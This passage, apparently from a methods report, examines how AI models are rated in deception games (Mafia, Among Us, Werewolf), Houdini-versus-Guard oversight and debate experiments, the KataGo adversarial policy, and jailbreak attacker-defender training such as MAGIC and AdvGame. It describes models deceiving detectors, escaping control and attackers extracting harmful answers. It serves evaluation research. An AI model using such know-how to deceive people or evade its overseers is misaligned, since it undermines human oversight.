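The simulation exaggerates the problem compared with the real leaderboard. For almost all pairings with a gap of at least 400 points in a given game, the simulated scheduler stopped after two games, while the real one scheduled an average of 6.9. With seven games of checkers instead of two, M's lead over N in the example would be 43 points, still far below 151, so the published ratings probably understate the gaps that an even schedule would produce.

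The schedule may also help explain why gaps between the unchanged models shrank as the pool grew. The scheduler scheduled 2,081 more games between them, and the results were closer to even than the earlier ratings predicted. But the share of games skipped was similar in both releases (60.3 percent with 23 models and 61.7 percent with 39), so the schedule is unlikely to fully explain the change.

Giving every pair of models equal weight appears to have a modest effect on their order. When Plomecka and colleagues refitted the ratings this way, 22 of the 741 pairs changed order, and no model moved by more than four places. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked fifth and sixth, were only about 5 points apart, so a small change in the method could swap them. The researchers describe their ratings as "conditional on the model pool, game set, filtering policy, and observed episodes".

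## Tournaments that rate deception and its detection

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the others, who know there are enemies in the group but not who they are. The best-known example is Mafia, also called Werewolf. Each night the killers choose a victim, and each day the survivors discuss who the killers might be and vote one player out. The killers win once they make up at least half of the survivors, and the others win if they vote out every killer first. Among Us works similarly, except that the innocent players, called crewmates, can also win by finishing their tasks.

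Safety researchers use these games because a player in the hidden role has to tell a consistent false story to listeners who are looking for lies. But the deceiver's win rate depends on both the deceiver and the listeners, so it can rise because the deceiver lies more skillfully or because the listeners miss more lies.

### Wins that owe little to lying

A deceiver can also win through its opponents' carelessness. In Chameleon, one of the games that He and colleagues tested, every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word and gives a clue to it. A caught Chameleon can still try to guess the word. Caught Chameleons guessed it in 63 percent of games where another player had said the word during the discussion, and in 15 percent of games where nobody had. GPT-5-mini players said it in 70 percent of their games and GPT-4o players in 96 percent, usually while explaining why someone's clue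 looked suspicious.

Win counts also don't show which lies worked. *WOLF* (2025) criticises earlier tests for recording who won without labelling which statements were lies or which lies the other players caught. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted impostors' statements in Among Us by type of deception and found no significant difference in the mix of types between games the impostors won and games they lost. The sorting was rough, since human coders agreed with each other on only 73 percent of statements.

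### Mixed teams in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso filled the seven seats in each game at random from their pool of 18 models, so a model's teammates were usually other models, and they won or lost together. Reasoning models were better at deception, but smaller and older models were about as good at detecting it. They concluded that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

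The unequal team sizes could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its players' strengths, and one model is 200 points better than the rest of the pool in both roles. It would add 100 points to its team's strength as one of two impostors, but only 40 as one of five crewmates. Its deception rating would then rise well above its detection rating, even though it is equally good at both. In the published chart, the deception ratings span roughly 300 points and the detection ratings about half that, which fits this explanation.

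A smaller experiment in the same study avoids the problem by filling each side with a single model. In 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, Llama won more often as the impostors and Phi-4 more often as the crewmates. This supports the view that the two skills can differ, but it compares only two models. Detection ratings also partly measure how well a crew completes its tasks, since it can win by finishing them and loses if it runs out of time.

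Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call their deception rating "unbounded". Elo ratings have no maximum, unlike scores on a fixed set of questions, which stop at 100 percent. In practice, though, the opponents limit what the rating can measure. If a model won all of about 228 games as an impostor, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it wins at least 98.7 percent of the time, which puts it at least 750 points above its opponents. A model that wins 99 percent of the time and one that wins 99.99 percent could be hard to tell apart from that many games, although their true ratings would differ by about 800 points. Separating them would require better crewmates or far more games.

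### Fixed opponents in Mini-Mafia

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) controlled the opponents more tightly. Their game, Mini-Mafia, has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then discuss for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the remaining villager's vote tends to decide the game.

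To compare how well the models deceive, the researchers had each of ten models play the mafioso against the same five "backgrounds". In each background, one model played both the detective and the villager. The table shows how often the mafioso won in 100 games for each combination of mafioso and background.

| Detective and villager | Average of ten mafiosos | DeepSeek V3.1 | Grok 3 Mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
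|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 9% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16% | 30% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35% | 40% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 58% | 47% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 51% | 59% | 35% |

Every mafioso faces the same opponents, but the choice of backgrounds still affects the ranking. Costa and Vicente score a mafioso in each background by how many standard deviations its win rate is above the average for all ten mafiosos, then average the five scores. Grok 3 Mini would rank first as a deceiver if only the GPT-5 Mini and Mistral backgrounds were used, but fifth if only the other three were. Chance may account for some of this difference, since Grok 3 Mini's leads over DeepSeek V3.1 in two of the backgrounds are within the margin of error.

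Their main method fits all the results at once. It also includes games in which the detective or the villager varies and one model plays the other two roles, for a total of 14,000 games. The formula is

log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d).

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. Only the relative values of m and d matter, so the researchers set the average m to 0, and they set the average v to 1. Adding a model to the pool can therefore change every model's values.

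The detective affects the result because a mafioso can win without lying well if the detective stays silent. In 70 percent of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. When DeepSeek V3.1 played both the mafioso and the villager, the mafioso won 83 percent of games with Llama as the detective and 31 percent with GPT-5 Mini as the detective.

With three numbers per model, the formula predicted the results of combinations left out of the fit with a typical error of about 8.5 percentage points. Chance alone would cause an error of 4 or 5 points in 100 games. The squared error was 76.6 percent lower than that from forecasting 50 percent every time, but that baseline is easy to beat because the mafia won only 35 percent of games overall. The same model filled at least two of the three roles in every combination, so the test does not show how well the formula predicts games between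 three different models.

### When the detectors are weak

Under this formula, a mafioso's skill matters less when the villager is a poor judge. If v is 0, the villager in effect guesses at random, and every mafioso wins half its games however well it lies. A mafioso whose skill exceeds the detective's by 1 unit wins 73 percent of games if v is 1, but only 55 percent if v is 0.2. These win rates correspond to Elo advantages of 174 and 35 points.

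The Mistral background comes close to this case, because the ten mafiosos' win rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and chance alone would produce about 5. With GPT-4.1 Mini in the other roles, the standard deviation is 13 points. The background scores still give both backgrounds the same weight, which magnifies the noise in the Mistral results. A lead of 8 percentage points in the Mistral background counts for 1.3 units, while a lead of 11 points in the GPT-4.1 Mini background counts for 0.9.

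Many models detect deception poorly. In the Werewolf games of He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77 percent of their day votes for a werewolf, compared with 39 percent for random voting, but the four smallest models did not reliably beat chance. In Chameleon, seven of the ten models did not reliably beat chance, and only one model did so in all six hidden-role games.

If a model's deception rating rises by 100 points, it has become better at beating the detectors in its pool. It may have learned to lie more convincingly, or it may just have stopped making mistakes that would give it away to anyone. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) report that in *LieCraft*, a hidden-role game designed for testing deception, models with up to 20 billion parameters sometimes announced that they were the traitor. A higher deception rating for such a model could just mean that it has learned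 not to reveal its role.

Evaluators can report results against the best detectors separately. In Mini-Mafia, the most successful mafioso against Grok 3 Mini, the best detector, won only 20 of 100 games. An average over the whole pool of detectors would hide this low success rate.

### Does deception improve faster than detection?

The Among Us results suggest that it does, but results from other tests differ. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied games between a "Houdini", which tries to escape control, and a "Guard", which tries to stop it. They measured how often each model won as Guard when every other model played Houdini. They then gave each model two ratings, one for each role, that best fit all these win rates under the Elo formula, and compared them with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability.

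In this version of Mafia, one Houdini faces five villagers. Ratings for deception and detection both rose with general ability, but the detection rating, called Guard, rose faster.

The way models are assigned to seats may explain part of the disagreement between the Mafia and Among Us results. The Mafia experiment treats the five villagers as a single Guard, so a model that is better at detection improves all five seats, whereas in Among Us it improves only one crewmate in five. The two tests could therefore produce opposite results for the same models. The games and the models also differ, and nobody has tried both seating arrangements with the same pool of models to measure how much each factor matters.

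Olson and colleagues randomly assigned 12 models to groups of five for more than 1,000 games, set in ten scenarios such as a hospital or an insurance company. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chose to cooperate or to sabotage the mission as a "defector". Models that were better at accusing defectors also tended to be more successful as defectors.

Letting players choose their role lets a test measure willingness to deceive as well as skill, but makes skill harder to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, but it chose that role only about 5 percent of the time. More than 90 percent of those defections came in two of the ten scenarios, a fantasy adventure and a criminal gang infiltrated by police. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected about 80 percent of the time, in every scenario. Claude's success may partly reflect the scenarios in which it chose to defect.

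In the ratings of He and colleagues, the direction differs between models even within one game. In Resistance, players choose teams for a series of missions, which hidden Spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models on the Resistance side, with a rating of 1296, but ranked near the middle as a Spy, at 1076. It did well on the Resistance side by keeping Spies off the teams it proposed. Its teams included a Spy 43 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for teams picked at random.

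Qwen2.5-3B had the opposite profile, with the lowest Resistance rating of all (603) but a Spy rating of 1050. The two models were 693 points apart on the Resistance side and only 26 points apart as Spies, a difference that a single rating for the game would not show.

Weak detectors could have narrowed the differences in how well the models performed as Spies. Six of the ten models were not reliably better than chance at choosing a team without Spies, and a skilled Spy has little advantage over a clumsy one against such opponents. GPT-5-mini was the best Resistance player in the pool, and since no model played against itself, it never had to deceive an opponent that good. Stronger opponents might reveal larger differences between the models as Spies, though not necessarily in GPT-5-mini's favour.

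The exact ranks are uncertain because each model played only 27 games on each side, which implies a standard error of at least 67 points. The rules can also contribute to the gap between a model's two ratings. Spies won 59 percent of games in a follow-up experiment with the same ten models, so playing as a Spy seems somewhat easier. Comparing models within the same role avoids this problem.

### Comparisons with people

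All the detectors in these tournaments were language models. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) note in *Hidden in Plain Text* that such ratings describe models relative to each other and cannot be compared with human performance. Similarly, the chess ratings of two groups of players who never play each other cannot be compared.

One study tried to compare deception by GPT-4o and by people, using the same judge for both. GPT-4o played all ten roles in 35 games of Mafia, and the human data came from 28 earlier games between people recruited online. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts, with the players' roles removed, and guessed which two players were the mafia. The study treated lower accuracy as a sign of better deception.

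The judge identified at least one mafia member in 52.3 percent of the model transcripts and 58.6 percent of the human ones. Kao and colleagues concluded that models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The difference of 6.4 points has a standard error of about 7 points even if the transcripts are treated as independent, which they were not, because the judge assessed each game again after every day of play. About 2.5 points of the difference come from the human games having slightly fewer players, which made a lucky guess more likely.

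The result reportedly held regardless of game length but reversed on the fourth day. The judge correctly judged 7 of 9 model games and 5 of 8 human games, which are too few games to support a conclusion either way.

The transcripts also differed greatly in length. The models wrote an average of 269 messages per game with 110 words each, while people wrote 73 messages with 6 words each. The model games thus contained nearly 70 times as much text. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not confuse the judge, because its accuracy improved as it read more days of a game. But that improvement does not show that the judge could read both kinds of transcript equally well.

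Even a clear result would have measured only how well models and people deceive GPT-4 Turbo. Testing whether models can deceive people requires human listeners. In *RogueAI* (2026), a person questions two models and tries to detect the deception. Another option is to mix people and models in the same games. Kao and colleagues mention an earlier Werewolf experiment that did this, though they think its fixed speaking turns may have helped the models.

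Comparing models with human players would also help to explain how models lie. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses what language models write when they play Werewolf in Chinese. It has no human comparison, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot show whether the patterns it found are specific to language models.

### Debate, and players who are not in the pool

Engels and colleagues also rated models in debates. Two debaters (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) decides who is right without seeing the source material. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models with greater general ability had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters.

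Engels and colleagues consider the flat Houdini rating promising for oversight because it suggests that a good judge may remain effective even when the debaters are very persuasive. However, both debaters count as the Houdini, so a more capable model argues better for both the right and the wrong answer, and large gains in persuasiveness could cancel out and leave the rating flat. The rating is weak evidence about debates where only the deceiver improves, or where both debaters work together to mislead the judge. The result also varied by topic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither rating changed much with general ability. Each set contained only 20 questions.

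The researchers then extended their fitted lines to stronger models. They considered a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks the next, and so on up to the target. For a target 400 Arena points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, they estimated that oversight would succeed 13.5 percent of the time in Mafia and 51.7 percent in Debate. The Debate figure is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing.

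The 14 models in the study span only 274 Arena points, from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was close to 400 points apart. The estimates assume that both ratings keep rising in a straight line beyond the tested range. This assumption can fail. In the researchers' own test case, a simple counting game, ratings stopped rising once the models had found the winning strategy. The estimate for Mafia would be too optimistic if Guards reached such a limit before Houdinis did, and too pessimistic if Houdinis reached it first.

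The calculation also assumes that results between absent players would be additive, meaning that the gap between two ratings is enough to predict who wins. A model stronger than any in the pool might use a kind of deception that none of the tested Guards has faced, and games between the existing models cannot show how the Guards would handle it.

### Setting a limit on deception

If a developer promised not to release any model with a deception rating above 1500, whether a model passed could depend entirely on its opponents. In Mini-Mafia, Claude Opus 4.1 won 15 percent of its games as the mafioso when Grok 3 Mini played the other roles, and 57 percent when GPT-4.1 Mini did. If an evaluator used only one of these opponents and set its rating to 1500, Opus would pass with a rating of about 1199 against Grok 3 Mini but fail with about 1549 against GPT-4.1 Mini. This 350-point difference is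 larger than the gap of about 300 points between the best and worst mafiosos against GPT-4.1 Mini.

The prompt can matter almost as much. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolf against itself and wrote a strategy guide based on them. With the guide in their prompts, its werewolves won 67 percent of 60 games against GPT-5-mini villagers without the guide, up from 37 percent, a gain of about 215 Elo points with the same model and opponents. A guide that GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone cut the win rate to 18 percent. In Mini-Mafia, deception scores under a 12-word prompt had a correlation of only about 0.5 with scores under the original detailed instructions. A model that scores below a limit might therefore exceed it with better instructions.

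A high rating also does not mean that a model is inclined to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso stress that their game measures the ability to deceive rather than the willingness, since an impostor has to deceive to win.

Comparisons within a pool are more reliable. DeepSeek V3.1 won more often than Llama 3.1 8B in all five Mini-Mafia backgrounds, so no reweighting of those backgrounds would reverse their order. Costa and Vicente can therefore say with some confidence that DeepSeek V3.1 is the better deceiver in this game, with these opponents and this prompt. Deciding whether either model is safe to release would require measuring how often it deceives the people or monitoring systems the developer relies on. A limit on that rate would mean the same thing after new models joined the pool, as long as the people or monitors stayed the same.

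## Tests with opponents trained to find a weakness

Evaluators can also train an opponent to beat one particular model. Such an opponent may do badly against all other models, so its results can be very far from additive.

### The KataGo adversary

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict their replies. The adversary started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Its training took about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

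KataGo plays better with more "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that it is superhuman above 128 visits, but the adversary won most games even when KataGo used far more.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

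The adversary is a weak Go player. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public Go server where it played more than 2,300 games, and one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

These results form a cycle, in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. The spinning-top study predicted few cycles among the strongest players, yet this cycle includes a superhuman program.

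### Why KataGo's ratings could not reveal the weakness

KataGo's Elo ratings come from games between its own networks, all of which learned through self-play and none of which had learned to set this trap. More games between them would have made the ratings more precise without exposing the weakness. Any other rating method based on the payoff matrix, including equilibrium ratings, would also have failed to reveal it, because the matrix included no games against an opponent like the adversary.

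Adding other strong Go programs would probably not have helped either. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo shared the weakness but did not exploit it in other programs. The adversary had never trained against either one, but it won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trap from the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero.

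Even if the organisers had entered the adversary, an average over many opponents would have hidden the problem. Suppose KataGo wins 90 percent of its games against each of 49 opponents but 3 percent against the adversary. Its average win rate over all 50 would still be 88 percent.

A ranking based only on games against the adversary would also be misleading. The adversary did poorly against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks, so that network would rank above the latest one. Games against the adversary are useful for finding a weakness, but they are a poor measure of how well a network plays Go.

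### Whether defences hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the trap was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

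Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary, then a new adversary learned to beat the defender. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each one.

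| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar opponents is clearest for the nine-round defender. With enough search, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The 42 percent in the table comes from another adversary, which trained for longer.

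The defender also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. This does not always happen in self-play. Ding (2026) notes in *ShuttleArena*, a study of simulated badminton, that a program can improve against its current opponents while getting worse against an older style.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed adversary takes few resources. A test that keeps the same adversaries for years may therefore show steady improvement while new adversaries still win easily.

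### Two defenders and two kinds of attacker

Safety tests of language models often pit an attacker that tries to get a harmful answer against a defender that should refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

Suppose defender X resists 90 percent of attempts by one kind of attacker and 40 percent by another, while defender Y resists 70 percent of both. If a share p of the attackers are of the first kind, X's average is

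0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

X's score exceeds Y's 70 percent only if p, the share of attackers of the first kind, is greater than 0.6. X and Y therefore tie with three attackers of the first kind and two of the second. Adding one more of the first kind puts X ahead at 73 percent, while adding one more of the second kind instead puts X behind at 65 percent.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacker and a defender in alternation, shows a similar pattern. The table compares MAGIC with SmoothLLM as ways of protecting the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, against five published attack methods. SmoothLLM runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt through the model and takes a majority vote.

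| Attack method | Attack success against SmoothLLM | Attack success against MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| PAIR | 20.9% | 21.9% |
| TAP | 40.6% | 30.6% |
| AutoDAN | 48.9% | 18.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45.3% | 30.3% |
| Average | 34.6% | 24.8% |

SmoothLLM does better against GCG and PAIR, though by only three of 320 prompts against PAIR. MAGIC does better against the other three methods and has the better average. SmoothLLM would rank first only if GCG made up more than about 71 percent of the attacks, assuming the other four methods were equally common.

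PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo each need a language model to write the attacks. Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to write them for every defender "to ensure a fair comparison". This stops a defender from looking better because its attacker was weaker, but the success rates still apply only to attacks written by Qwen2.5-7B.

Training an attacker can greatly raise its success rate against the same model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a method called AdvGRPO to train attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stayed the same throughout. They tested the attackers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With one message per request, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 29 to 69.5 percent after training. With up to five messages per request, the success rate of a larger attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 60 to 91 percent.

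### Training partners and unseen opponents

When an attacker and a defender train together, their results against each other may be a poor guide to how either would do against other opponents. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, make this point about their own method, AdvGame, which trains the two as separate models at the same time. They write that the defender's resistance to its partner "is expected", and they also test it against three attack methods not used in training. The table gives the attack success rates for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Self-RedTeam, an earlier method, trains one model in both roles.

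| Defender | AdvGame's attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The attack methods make different numbers of attempts, so it is safer to compare defenders within a column than across columns. When the attacker is AdvGame's own partner, the attack success rate is about 30 points lower against AdvGame's defender than against Self-RedTeam's. The gap is just as large with PAIR and TAP, so using the partner did not give AdvGame's defender an unfair advantage compared with using those two methods. AdvGame's defender has no lead against GCG.

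Paulus and colleagues designed the defence against attacks in readable language, which PAIR and TAP produce but GCG does not. In this test, the kind of attack mattered more than whether the defender had trained against that particular attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their attackers on three models that the attackers had not trained against. The five-message attacker, which succeeded 91 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, succeeded 82 percent of the time against Phi-4-mini, 88.5 percent against Llama 3.1 8B and 86 percent against Gemma 2 9B. The single-message attacker's success rate fell further, from 79.5 percent to between 61 and 68.5 percent. Most of the skill therefore carried over, but one cannot tell from these figures exactly how much was specific to GPT-4.1, because some targets may be harder to attack than others.

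Wen and colleagues reported results that account for this difference. They ran their attacker against five defenders, before and after training, using the same 600 harmful requests. The last column shows the change in success rate in Elo points.

| Defender | Attack success before training | Attack success after training | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% | +146 |
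| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% | +123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% | +90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% | +58 |
| MAGIC's defender (the training partner) | 10.5% | 9.0% | −30 |

If results were additive, the gain would be the same against every defender, apart from chance. The average gain is 104 points against the four outside defenders, but there is a loss of 30 points against the partner. This 134-point difference is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

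The attacker improved during training, but its partner learned to resist it, so testing the attacker only against that partner would suggest that the training had achieved nothing.

Defenders trained with AdvGRPO also performed unevenly on attacks from outside their training. Attacks on the better of the two succeeded 1.7 percent of the time on the WildGuardTest set of test prompts and 4.7 percent on HarmBench, but 21.2 percent on WildJailbreak and 24 percent on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this happened because the attacker settled on a narrow range of approaches during training, so the defender may have had little practice against others.

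### The target model, the judge and harmless users

A match between an attacker and a defender often includes a third model. In ACEA, a testing platform by Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), the defender is a separate program that protects a target model. The defender can block an attack, rewrite it, or filter the target's reply. A language model then judges whether the attack succeeded.

In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence got a perfect score of 1.000 without blocking anything, because the target model refused all 30 attacks on its own. The same thing happened with a second target model. Every defence gets a perfect score with such a target, so more rounds of the same attacks would not show which defence is better.

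ACEA therefore records what stopped each attack. Its "attributed defence rate" counts only the rounds in which the defence itself blocked the attack or filtered the reply. The minimal defence scored 0.000 on this measure. A working defence from another developer, which blocked all six attacks it faced, scored 1.000 on both measures.

The attributed rate still credits the defence for blocking attacks that the target would have refused anyway. ACEA identifies these by also running blocked attacks on the target, without delivering the answers. A separate score measures how much harm the defence prevented.

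The judge can also affect the comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their own results with AdvGame results taken from the paper by Paulus and colleagues. But the two papers report different attack success rates on WildJailbreak for the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9 percent in one and 69.6 percent in the other. They used different judges, and other settings may also have differed. AdvGame's lower attack success rate on that test, 8.5 percent compared with 21.2 percent for AdvGRPO, could therefore be partly due to how each paper measured success.

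Changing the judge does not always matter this much. Wen and colleagues had two judges assess the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to HarmBench requests. One counted 25.6 percent as successful attacks and the other 24.1 percent.

A defender can also score well by refusing almost everything, so the test needs harmless users as well as attackers. Wen and colleagues trained one version of their defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. On WildJailbreak, 12.7 percent of attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 19.8 percent against the version trained with the full method. However, the version trained without an attacker answered only 49.6 percent of harmless requests worded like attacks, while the full-method version answered 96.8 percent.

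### Average-case and worst-case scores

A defender's average-case score is its mean result over the attackers in the pool, and its worst-case score is its result against the most successful attacker. In the invented example, Y's worst-case score is 70 percent resistance and X's is 40 percent, however many attackers of each kind the organisers enter.

In real tests, too, a defence can improve a model's average score but worsen its worst-case score. Wen and colleagues tested Self-Eval, a defence in which the model checks its own answers for harm before releasing them. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate across the five attack methods from 55 to 50 percent. But against AutoDAN-Turbo, the most successful method, the rate rose from 75 to 89 percent. The larger Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern.

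The right score depends on whether attackers can choose their methods. To estimate how many harmful answers ordinary users will receive, a developer needs an average weighted by how often each kind of request occurs. To decide whether a model is safe to release against determined attackers, the developer should rely mainly on the worst case. Attackers can try several methods and share the one that works, so the mix of methods in the test does little to predict what the model will face.

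Repeated attempts make the difference larger. Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's defender on 158 harmful requests, using ten attack strategies for each. On average, a strategy succeeded 43 percent of the time, but at least one of the ten succeeded for 85.4 percent of the requests, which is the figure that matters to someone who needs only one harmful answer.

The safety guarantees proved for these methods also differ in strength. The Self-RedTeam paper proves that at equilibrium, the defender's average safety score is acceptable for every prompt, which still permits an occasional harmful answer if the other answers make up for it. Wen and colleagues proved a stronger result for their version of the game, in which the defender sees the prompt before choosing its best answer. If every prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal, then the highest-scoring answers are safe, and the defender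 gives only those at equilibrium. Actual training only approximates the equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only what the judge counts as safe.

Luck can also inflate the highest success rate in a pool of attackers, just as it can inflate the score of the best private variant on Arena. If ten attackers each have a true success rate of 20 percent and make 100 attempts, the highest measured rate will average about 26 percent. Running the apparent winner again on new requests would correct this.

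More seriously, the pool may not contain the most dangerous attacker. Apart from sampling error, the highest success rate in the pool is a lower bound on the best possible attacker's success rate. Adding attackers can raise the highest rate but never lower it, so a model that has faced 50 attackers may look less safe than one that has faced five, even if it is safer.

Wang and colleagues describe their Go adversary as this kind of lower bound. Finding the best possible opponent is not feasible in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Inputs to language models vary far more than moves on a Go board, so evaluators cannot check every possible attack on a language model either.

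Evaluators can still report how hard they searched for a weakness. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that wins. The nine-round defence helped by this measure. An adversary reached a 94 percent win rate against KataGo without these defences, at 4,096 visits, after about 1,200 GPU-days of training. Progress against the nine-round defender stalled at a 4 percent win rate at the same setting. The longer-trained adversary that later won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits used about a quarter as much computing power as the defender's training.

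## Equilibrium and voting methods for combining results

A Bradley-Terry rating gives each opponent a weight equal to the number of games played against it, so whoever chooses the entrants and the schedule also chooses the weights. Some researchers use game theory to derive the weights from the payoff matrix instead. Others treat each game or task as a voter and combine the results with a voting rule. Several of these methods stop clones from distorting a ranking, but none can correct for missing opponents.

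### Nash equilibrium for a payoff matrix

In a simple game, two managers each pick a player from the same pool without knowing the other's choice, and the two players then play each other. A manager may also pick at random, using a mix such as player A half the time and player B half the time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixes, one for each manager, in which neither manager could do better by changing only their own.

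One manager's gain is the other's loss, and both choose from the same pool, so an equilibrium mix at least breaks even, on average, against every player in the pool. If one player beats all the others, the mix consists of that player alone. In the 75 percent cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the mix is one third of each. A manager who picked A more often than B would lose on average to one who always picked C.

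### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues turn the equilibrium into ratings in three steps:

1. Convert each win rate in the payoff matrix into log-odds.
2. Find the equilibrium mix. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with maximum entropy).
3. Rate each player by its average log-odds against that mix.

The best possible rating is 0, and every player with positive weight in the mix receives it. The table shows the method's results for the cycle in which each win rate is about 99 percent, first with all three players, then with a second copy of C, and then with one player missing.

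| Pool | Weights in the equilibrium mix | Ratings in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | all 0 |
| A, B, C, second C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | all 0 |
| A, B | 1, 0 | A 0, B −798 |
| B, C | 1, 0 | B 0, C −798 |
| C, A | 1, 0 | C 0, A −798 |

The two copies of C split the one-third weight that C had before, so the clone has no effect. When all four entrants had equal weight, adding the same clone put B about 400 points above A.

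Leaving a player out can determine who ranks first. Without C, A ranks first, 798 points ahead of B. Without A, B ranks first, and without B, C does. Nash averaging can detect a copy because its results match another entrant's, but the payoff matrix contains no information about a player who never took part.

Adding the missing opponent can also give a strange result, because in any three-player cycle all three ratings are 0, however lopsided the games. KataGo, the adversary trained to beat it, and an amateur who beats the adversary would therefore all tie.

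In the earlier game of X, Y and Z, Nash averaging correctly ranks X first, whereas Bradley-Terry put Y first. X beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, so it gets all the weight. Y and Z then tie at −35 because only their results against X count, even though Y beats Z 95 percent of the time.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' poker tournament shows the same tradeoff. GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against each opponent, so Nash averaging on the match results would give it all the weight. The very weak GPT-5 mini, whose losses may have affected the order of the other models, would no longer influence their ratings. But o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 would tie at −56, since each won 42 percent of its matches against GPT-5.2. Each of those ratings would depend on only about 200 matches, with a standard error of roughly 25 points, and the other 1,600 matches each model played would not affect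 its rating.

### Small errors and large jumps

The equilibrium mix can change abruptly when a single win rate changes slightly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B and B beats C, each about 82 percent of the time, while A and C are almost evenly matched. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three players form a cycle and all have a rating of 0. If A has the edge instead, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to about −261 even though B's own results are the same.

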